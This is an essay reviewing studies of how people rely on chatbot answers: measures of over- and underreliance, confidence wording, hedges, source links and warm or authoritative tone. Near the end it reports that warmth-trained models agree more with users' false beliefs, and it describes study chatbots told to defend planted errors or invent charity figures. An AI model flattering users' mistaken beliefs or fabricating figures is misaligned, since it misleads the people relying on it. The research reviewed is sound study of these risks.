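Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two ways of showing AI suggestions to 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's suggestions along with the X-ray. The other eight had to record their own conclusions before seeing the suggestions. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The second group revised only 70 of their 10,560 initial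 judgements, or about 5% of those in which they had disagreed with the AI.

The AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall, so sticking to their own judgment was not always wise. But on findings where experts usually agree, the radiologists who decided first did slightly better when the AI was wrong, with 66% accuracy against 62%, and slightly worse when it was right, with 94% against 96%. The groups were small, so none of these gaps is certain, but they fit the objection. If the same thing happens with chatbots, two-step studies will exaggerate underreliance and miss some of the overreliance that occurs when people simply ask and read.

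Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating each participant's first answer instead of asking for it. Researchers would have other people do the task without AI, then use their answers to build a model that predicts what each participant would have said. More simply, researchers could assign people at random to work with or without the chatbot and compare the two groups. That comparison shows whether the chatbot helps on average, but it can't identify the people whom the chatbot misled.

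A third option is to choose questions that hardly anyone can answer unaided. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil (Colombia). A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and for each person it was right on three and wrong on three. Few people would have known the answers, so the researchers could compare how often people agreed with the chatbot when it was right and when it was wrong, without asking for a first guess.

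Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Earlier researchers had usually just asked people whether they had checked. Even with web access, participants still made both kinds of error. Some checked everything and others checked nothing, depending more on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, than on the answer in front of them. People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search did not. Because participants chose how to check, this doesn't prove that a second AI is the better check.

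### Long answers and questions with no right answer

All of these measures need an answer that is either right or wrong, but real chatbots often produce several paragraphs, some sound and some not. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) points out that most research looks at a single exchange, whereas a chatbot can elaborate, answer objections and restate its position. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that there may be no single correct answer when people ask for personal or moral advice. For example, if someone asks a chatbot whether to move closer to her sister, a researcher can't mark the reply as right or wrong.

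Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these difficulties call for new measures and suggest three changes. The first is to measure how much of an answer people use, and when. Researchers could compare a user's finished text with the chatbot's by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, or by comparing the meaning of each sentence and paragraph. In a long conversation, they could track whether an early suggestion shapes later decisions. These methods suit open-ended writing, but they can't show whether people were right to rely on the chatbot, because copying an excellent paragraph word for word is reasonable.

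Planting errors in the answers avoids this problem. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers put 11 errors into the chatbot's account of the article and 20 into its travel advice. One error replaced particulates with cells in a statement about what sneezing flushes out. For these two tasks, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in each person's final text.

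The researchers also logged every click, scroll and paste. In the travel task, people who over-relied most typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who over-relied least typically did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. A developer might use such signals to warn users while they work, without needing to know the right answer. But this pasting behavior is only correlated with over-reliance, and someone who has already checked a paragraph may paste it whole too. The travel score can mislead because a person who writes a short itinerary will repeat fewer errors even without noticing any. The chatbot also had instructions to defend its errors when challenged, which may have made them harder to catch than ordinary errors.

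For longer sessions, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) divided records of people programming with a chatbot into chunks, each with its own goal, such as adding one feature. The researchers then judged whether the chatbot's help in each chunk was good and whether the person used it. Ignoring a helpful reply counted as underreliance, and applying it correctly counted as appropriate reliance. This method keeps the logic of the eight cases without requiring people to answer first, but someone has to decide where each chunk begins and whether the help was good.

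Ibrahim and colleagues' second suggestion is to judge reliance by its outcome. A person over-relies if they use the chatbot and don't achieve what they wanted, and under-relies if they fail without it but would have succeeded with it. When the chatbot gives advice, researchers might have to wait days or weeks for the outcome. Judging by outcome would let them study Ruth's question about moving house, but it confuses bad judgement with bad luck. If Tom follows sound advice about his cough and is still coughing a month later because he has caught a cold, he hasn't over-relied on the chatbot. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing large groups, in which luck should roughly even out, but they still couldn't tell whether Tom himself had over-relied.

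The third is to collect other evidence alongside reliance, such as whether people click on sources, how confident they feel in their final answers, and how they are doing afterwards. If people use a chatbot heavily but rarely check its answers, that may be a warning sign even while the answers are right. Ibrahim and colleagues propose all three but do not test them.

They also expect the problem to outlast today's error-prone systems, because as chatbots improve, their remaining mistakes become more convincing and harder to find. But fewer mistakes could still mean less harm, and checking everything a very reliable system produces may waste time. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly errors become rarer, how much less people check, and how serious the remaining errors are.

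Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of harm from overreliance outside the laboratory is limited, partly because good measures are lacking. For a rough idea of the scale, they used three language models to classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. All three models classified 147 of the incidents, or 11%, as involving overreliance.

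One of the researchers then classified 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with the models on 78. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.53. The researcher disagreed with about three in ten of the models' overreliance labels in this sample. The count also covers AI of every kind, not only chatbots. More importantly, the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. If a patient follows a chatbot's bad advice about two medicines and feels ill for a week, probably nobody will connect the illness to the advice. The 11% is therefore a very poor guide to how often people over-rely on chatbots in everyday life.

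## Do readers understand what an answer says and how certain it is?

Readers sometimes seem to trust a chatbot too much or too little when they have actually misread its answer. Suppose Tom skims the lisinopril reply, misses the word "don't" and stops his tablets. Researchers who recorded only his behaviour would conclude that he rejected good advice, although he believes he is following it. Teaching him to trust the chatbot more would not help, but clearer wording might. Researchers need to find out what he thought the answer said.

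### Three tests of clarity

The simplest test is a set of comprehension questions, such as "What should you do before you stop taking the tablets?" The scores make it easy to compare two versions of a reply. However, the questions reveal mistakes only on points the researcher thought to ask about, and a question can hint at its answer. If the researcher asks whether the tablets are definitely to blame, Tom might notice the word "may" for the first time.

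Researchers can test understanding by asking readers to restate the answer in their own words. Doctors do this with patients and call it "teach-back". It shows what readers kept and what they dropped, but a reader who leaves out the word "may" might have understood it and thought it not worth repeating. Someone also has to judge how close each restatement is to the original.

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking as they read, which can show where a misunderstanding starts and why. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 16 people. Each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with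 it in nine of them. Their confidence averaged 6.15 in those nine cases, compared with 5.97 when they agreed with a right answer.

The participants' spoken comments were more informative than these small numbers. Nine of the 16 took ChatGPT's explanations as more or less faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, a belief that a comprehension question about the Olympics would not have uncovered. But a chatbot's explanation is more text that supports the answer, and it may have little to do with the computation that produced the answer.

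Thinking aloud can also change how people behave. These participants opened sources in 63.8% of the cases where they could, compared with 25.8% in an online experiment by the same team. They were probably more diligent because a researcher was listening on a video call.

The online experiment suggests that people may read shallowly when nobody is listening to them. In it, 308 people saw prepared answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Three of the 12 wrong answers with explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still agreed with the self-contradicting answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Some of that difference may come from the questions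 themselves, since only three had contradictory explanations.

### Judging certainty from wording

Readers notice how sure an answer sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on a trivia answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it opened with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it opened with "I am certain it's". All the percentages the paper lists are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

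This sensitivity helps readers only if confidently worded answers are more likely to be correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answers and, in most cases, its explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some participants got multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

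The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to 1. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

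They used two measures. The first, *calibration error*, shows how far confidence departs from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

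Suppose Maya judges 100 answers. She gives 50 of them a 0.9 chance of being right, and 30 (60%) are right. She gives the other 50 a 0.6 chance, and 25 (50%) are right. The gaps between her estimates and the actual rates are 0.3 and 0.1, so her calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

Maya could have got a perfect score by giving every answer a 0.55 chance of being right, because 55 of the 100 were right, but she would not have known which ones to check. The second measure, *AUC* (area under the curve), shows how well her confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

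Maya's 55 right and 45 wrong answers make 2,475 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 750 pairs, lower confidence in 500, and equal confidence in 1,225. Ties count as half, so her AUC is (750 + 612.5) / 2,475, or about 0.55, which is barely better than guessing.

Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study did only slightly better when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Each cell below gives calibration error, then AUC. The last column shows the results when the wording matched the model's confidence.

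| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary wording | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.14 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

The models' probabilities were useful for telling which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at spotting the model's mistakes.

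The evidence that people overestimate chatbots is weaker. On trivia, people's calibration error was close to the model's. The researchers also chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-4o got 63% of the trivia right, compared with 85% in a larger sample. Someone who reasonably expected 85% would have looked overconfident. That expectation can't explain the low AUCs, though, because AUC depends only on how people ranked the answers.

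### Longer explanations and matched wording

Of the 301 participants, 179 saw altered explanations. The researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", at three lengths. Long versions were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and the expression of certainty, in about nine words.

People were more confident in answers with more certain wording. They were also more confident in longer answers, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions. A developer who lengthens a chatbot's answers may therefore make them more convincing without giving readers any better reason to believe them.

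A later experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), did not find this effect. The length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how much they persuaded people. But personalising the answers added only about 21 words, far less than the difference between Steyvers and colleagues' long and short versions. Length also changed with personalisation, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

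To estimate the benefit of matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as fitting a confidence of up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" as fitting 0.65 to 0.75, and "sure" as fitting anything higher. Participants never used a chatbot that adjusted its wording this way. The researchers also picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. For GPT-3.5, readers' AUC averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs tried, still higher than the 0.59 for ordinary wording.

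The altered explanations differed in content as well as tone, because the researchers had told the model to explain why it was unsure. For one physics question, GPT-3.5 first expressed doubt about the correct answer, A, and then declared that the answer was D, so readers had reasons to doubt the reply besides its uncertain wording. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models reworded their original explanations instead, and the results were similar.

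Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. They could tell which of the model's answers to doubt but didn't know which option to choose instead. In everyday life, Tom could ring a pharmacist once he knew the chatbot's answer was doubtful.

### Do newer models know when they are wrong?

Matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence predicts whether the answer is right. The three models Steyvers and colleagues studied are now several generations old, and much of the newer research tests models but not readers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were right, and that their overconfidence grew as questions got harder. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions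 and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Both looked at the confidence a model states when asked, whereas Steyvers and colleagues used probabilities from inside the model. These two measures can differ greatly. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives results for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on a set of factual questions. Confidence stated in words had an AUC of 0.52 for telling right answers from wrong ones, while a measure based on internal probabilities had an AUC of 0.66. Stated confidence was far better at predicting whether the model would decline to answer, with an AUC of 0.94.

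*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the unusual task in its title. For five of them, stated confidence either was no useful guide to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's. A developer who asked a chatbot how sure it was and printed the reply could therefore give readers hedges that are almost uninformative. Internal probabilities look like a better basis for hedges, though at 0.66 they would still leave many wrong answers without a warning.

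*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), the closest newer work with human readers, found that people relied on about 65% of confidently worded answers across the languages tested. Multiplying such rates by how often a model is confidently wrong gave a nearly 10% risk that someone would rely on a confidently wrong answer from GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the comparison. This assumes that people are as likely to rely on a confident answer when it is wrong as when it is right. Steyvers and colleagues' low AUCs suggest that this is roughly true for questions people can't answer themselves.

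### What readers think "confidence" means

Developers can also show a chatbot's confidence outside the text of its answer, as a label or percentage. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) began their study, *When Should I Trust This?*, by interviewing eight Americans aged 16 to 29. They showed the interviewees mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with notes such as "85%" or "high confidence" below the reply.

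Everyone interviewed wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

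These readings would lead people to act differently. Someone who takes "85%" as the chance that the answer is correct should expect about three in 20 such answers to be wrong, while someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked the answer may not check it themselves. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but it shows that a bare percentage is ambiguous.

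Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 42% for games and role-play. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of their least common ways of checking an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave.

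Finally, the researchers showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions of the answer were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer, for example, gave a starting dose five times too high. The screenshots had no indicator, a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed. The researchers set any confidence level to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

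On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Right answers also got 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence level was meaningless, but it affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small.

The format made little difference to readers' initial trust, with gaps of only about 0.13 to 0.16 of a standard deviation. Readers trusted plain labels and source icons most and percentages least, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. These comparisons combined the high- and low-confidence versions, so they don't show which format informed readers best.

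The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. Among those who had seen a confidence level, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. An indicator adds nothing once people know whether the answer was right, but it could still help in everyday use, when people often have to decide before they know.

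Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should err towards showing low confidence, because people punish confident mistakes more harshly. The evidence for this is weak. Trust fell an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence answer and 0.41 after a low-confidence one, but the first group may have started with more trust. Marking every answer "low confidence" might protect a chatbot's reputation, but it would not help readers decide which answers to check.

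People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others. Warren and colleagues think the confidence indicators were also less effective for medical answers, but in their tests the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly by topic. They assigned the confidence levels at random and gave people no decisions to make, so the experiment can't show whether accurate indicators would improve decisions.

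### Better judgement or just less trust?

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether warning people that an answer is uncertain makes them more careful about wrong answers or makes them doubt every answer. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. In one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The table gives the estimated share of questions that people got right.

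| Group | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges helped people avoid some of the AI's mistakes, apparently without making them reject more of its right answers. The overall improvement from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people who had no AI.

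The hedges helped partly because people checked more answers. In the first-person group, they reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Their general beliefs about the system's ability and honesty hardly changed, but they were less willing to use it again, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges.

These results depend on the AI being wrong half the time. People in the first-person group did about 3 percentage points worse on hedged answers than on unhedged ones when the AI was right, and about 8 points better when it was wrong. If the same differences held for a chatbot that hedged everything and was right on 95 questions out of 100, its readers would lose about three right answers and gain less than one. This calculation is rough because the differences are uncertain and people would probably learn to ignore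 a hedge they saw every time. But it shows why a developer needs to hedge the answers most likely to be wrong, rather than right and wrong answers alike, as Kim and colleagues did.

They also asked participants who had seen hedges why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of 186 people, 102 thought it could not answer, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few gave reasons unrelated to the answer, such as avoiding liability or appearing more human. The wording affected what people blamed. In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed unreliable information or a hard question. Microsoft now recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that such measures can backfire and that developers should test them with their own users.

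In the Theta experiment, links to sources helped readers reject wrong answers. When the chatbot was wrong and gave no explanation, people got 31.8% of questions right with sources and 21.8% without. When it was right and gave no explanation, they got 73.4% with sources and 67.2% without. An explanation without sources lowered accuracy to 17.2% when Theta was wrong and raised it to 78.2% when Theta was right. With both an explanation and sources, accuracy was 23.1% when Theta was wrong and 79.9% when it was right. A developer who adds a long explanation beside the links may therefore undo much of their benefit when the chatbot is wrong.

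Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any of the links. When Theta was wrong, participants who had opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had not. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, which could explain some of the difference. All the sources in the study were real and relevant. If a chatbot invents a source, people who don't click on it have no way of noticing.

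Links can reassure people even when they don't open them. Some participants said that the presence of sources made an answer more credible, and people felt surer of their final answers when sources were present, even if Theta was wrong. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people chose the more trustworthy of two answers before and after seeing added information about them. Sources raised trust the most for factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored them for subjective ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated a chatbot's claims about data as more accurate and reliable when the claims had citations. These ratings alone don't show whether people checked anything.

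Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees admitted they might skip a source if they were in a hurry. They preferred designs that put the relevant passage next to the claim, so they could compare the two without leaving the conversation. The researchers' large experiment did not test such designs.

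## When does tone make an answer seem authoritative?

Readers who never open a chatbot's sources must judge its answer by how it reads. Length and stated confidence affect their judgement, and a friendly greeting or a formal tone might too. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers write two versions of an answer that make the same claims in different tones. They show each version to a random half of their participants and compare how much each group believes the answer.

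The comparison fails if the claims change along with the style. Suppose a researcher has a chatbot rewrite the lisinopril reply to sound friendlier and gets "Oh no, you poor thing! It's almost certainly the tablets." If Tom believes this version more readily, the reason may be the sympathy or the words "almost certainly", which weren't in the original. Researchers can prevent this by preparing the answers in advance and comparing them claim by claim, but then participants are mostly reading a fixed text. Researchers who want a real conversation usually instruct a live chatbot to behave in a certain way, and so lose control over the claims in its answers.

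Researchers also use a *manipulation check*, asking people to rate or name the style of an answer to see whether they noticed the difference. If readers can't tell the authoritative version from the timid one, they will probably trust both equally, even if a noticeably authoritative tone would affect trust.

### The same answer in a warmer style

In their experiment with obscure questions, Yazan and colleagues controlled the content unusually well by generating neutral answers first and then having a chatbot rewrite them in a warm style. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. People rated the warm chatbot as warmer, but they also rated the neutral one above the midpoint of the scale.

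People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when its tone was warm than when it was neutral (p = 0.03). In a statistical model, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement. Someone with a one-in-two chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral version would have about a two-in-three chance of accepting it from the warm version.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it just missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may make any answer more persuasive. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. One possible reason is that each question had three wrong options, so some people who agreed with the chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have picked a different wrong one. The experiment may also have been too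 small to detect a loss of accuracy.

Warmth also did not significantly change whether people looked things up, so there is no clear sign that it made the answers seem more authoritative. Warmth alone may not explain the higher agreement, because the warm answers also had extra opening and closing sentences, and "Amazing question!" is flattering as well as friendly.

### False health advice from a chatty assistant

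Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes people more willing to believe false health information. They recruited 477 people for a preregistered experiment. McVerry (2026) describes the procedure in a university news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The researchers told participants they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list, received false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style, and then rated how credible the information was. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

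People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar explain this through the *negative machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people think of machines as mechanical and unable to make subjective judgements or detect emotions. They say a conversational style makes people less likely to think "it's only a machine" and hesitate before believing a chatbot's answer.

The effect of style is better established than this explanation. The researchers assigned styles at random but couldn't do the same with participants' thoughts, so they had to infer that the weaker heuristic led to the higher trust. In an earlier conference abstract reporting the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the effect to social presence, the feeling of being with someone. Both explanations may be partly right.

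The experiment also tested ways of prompting people to check replies. One group got no prompt, and a second saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third could click a button to find out whether evidence supported the reply, and a fourth had to click it before continuing. McVerry reports that nearly half of the people who had a choice clicked the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked, so the warning icon alone did not reduce it.

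People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful than those who didn't. The compulsory button is a fairer test because people were assigned to use it at random. But a compulsory button on every answer would probably annoy users, and about half of them might ignore an optional one.

The assistant always gave false information, so any loss of trust was an improvement. The experiment can't show whether a conversational style also makes people more willing to believe good advice, or whether the button would have reassured them about a true answer. A hospital would want to know both, because its patients also need to believe the chatbot's correct advice, such as not to stop taking their tablets.

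### Sounding capable and giving better answers

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 115 people had more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. Each person discussed biology, nineteenth-century US history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 people, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth (friendliness) and competence. For the other 57, they varied its *cognitive empathy* (grasping another person's point of view) and *affective empathy* (sharing another person's feelings).

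Each quality had a minimal, medium and maximal level, which made nine combinations per group. Everyone tried all nine, with two exchanges for each, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on trust and other measures. The table shows the average change in ratings when the researchers raised a quality from minimal to maximal.

| Quality raised | Trust | Rated competence | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
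| Competence | +2.31 | +2.97 | No significant change |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.40 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.80 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No significant change | No significant change | +0.49 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Warmth had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, and competence had no significant effect on it. Making a chatbot warmer could therefore make it seem much more human but raise trust only a little.

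However, the large effect of competence is not evidence about tone. The researchers' instructions to the chatbot covered both the content and the manner of its replies, and they defined competence by traits such as intelligence and skilfulness as well as confidence. A chatbot playing a minimally competent character will probably give worse answers. Participants rated the most competent version about three points more useful than the least competent one on a seven-point scale. They may well have trusted it more for the sensible reason that it helped them more.

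A similar problem affects the finding that cognitive empathy raised trust and affective empathy did not. The instructions to show more cognitive empathy raised participants' ratings of cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, but raised their ratings of competence by 0.80. The instructions to show more affective empathy raised ratings of cognitive empathy by more, 0.46 points. Participants may have trusted the chatbot more because it answered their questions better, whether or not they felt that it understood them.

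Kadambi and colleagues found no sign that the smaller effect of warmth depended on competence, so friendliness apparently increased trust in a poor chatbot about as much as in a good one. Nearly all of the increase came between minimal and medium warmth. Making an already friendly chatbot friendlier might therefore add little trust. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, however, extra warmth still increased agreement with wrong answers, even though people had found the neutral version fairly warm.

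These results may not apply to most users. The participants' average age was under 21, and most came from a university's student research pool. They also encountered nine versions of the chatbot in one session, which probably made the differences more obvious than they would be to someone who uses one chatbot every day. The researchers measured trust with a single question, "To what extent do you trust this AI?", which doesn't show whether a person believed any particular answer.

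### An authoritative style that many readers missed

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) found that an authoritative style did not change trust. In the study, 360 people in the UK and the European Union chatted for three minutes with Alex, a chatbot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Alex had eight versions, all based on GPT-4o. Each was either authoritative or submissive, optimistic or pessimistic, and rational or emotional.

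The researchers told the authoritative versions to make statements, avoid questions and say "we" more than "I". They told the submissive ones to be apologetic and hesitant and ask frequent questions. After the chat, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate and completed a trust questionnaire. Authority had no significant effect on donations or trust. People thought the submissive versions slightly more benevolent, but this result was only borderline significant. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points.

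Authority may have made no difference because many people did not recognise it. As a manipulation check, the researchers asked 193 other people to chat with the same bots and identify their styles. These people correctly identified the optimistic or pessimistic attitude 89% of the time and the rational or emotional style 74%, but the authoritative or submissive style only 59%. Fewer than a quarter recognised the submissive style in the two versions that were also optimistic. Genç and colleagues suggest that cheerfulness may sound confident and hide the signs of submissiveness.

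The researchers also used software to count types of words in 800 sample replies. The submissive chatbots said "I" and "me" more, but the authoritative ones did not use significantly more words expressing certainty. Readers respond strongly to phrases such as "I am certain", so the experiment may have left out one of the most effective ways to sound authoritative. The experiment is evidence that these instructions had little effect, but very weak evidence that authority doesn't matter.

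The different tasks may also help explain why Kadambi and colleagues found large effects and Genç and colleagues found small ones. People who ask about biology want the right answer and have reason to care whether the chatbot is reliable. When a chatbot asks for money, people know it is meant to get something from them, and a commanding manner might make them wary. Each of Genç and colleagues' participants also met only one version of Alex and had nothing to compare it with.

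The two experiments agree better on competence than on trust. Genç and colleagues told their rational chatbots to use statistics and research. These chatbots scored 0.36 points higher on competence than the emotional ones, which told personal stories. As in the other experiment, people saw more competence when the instructions changed the content of the replies. But the researchers had told the chatbots to make up realistic data for the invented charity, so people seem to have thought the rational versions more competent partly because of made-up numbers. A chatbot that invents precise figures in answer to a medical question might seem more authoritative for the same reason, though this experiment didn't test that.

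### Warmer models that make more mistakes

When researchers prepare the answers, they decide how many will be wrong, but a developer who makes a real chatbot friendlier can't assume that its accuracy will stay the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five language models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then *fine-tuned* the five models on the rewritten replies, which means they trained the finished models further on these new examples.

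The researchers asked the original and warm models the same questions. Averaged across models and tasks, warmth training raised the share of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions, 8.4 for questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

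When the user's message expressed sadness, the warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals. When it stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points, because the warm models agreed with the user more often. When it expressed both emotion and a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points. A warmer model might be most dangerous for a user like Ruth, who is miserable after several bad nights and has decided that stopping her tablets will help.

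Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above them. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also sometimes lowered accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

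The researchers don't know why warmth has this effect. People often soften the truth to be kind, so models may have learned from human writing that warmth and agreement go together. The people who rated answers during the models' earlier training may also have preferred warm answers to correct ones. The experiment did not test either explanation.

All five models date from 2024, and a developer with newer models and more elaborate training may be able to avoid the problem. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer, but they have not shown that this works. They also note that messages combining a factual question with personal feelings may be rare in practice, so their tests may overstate the risk. The tests could also understate it for companion chatbots, because the researchers trained the models on a broad mix of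 ordinary conversations, and developers of those chatbots may use conversations that are far more emotional.

A developer could easily miss the loss of accuracy, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often. The one exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. An experiment that shows readers the same claims in two styles would not reveal the loss either, because it keeps accuracy the same in both.

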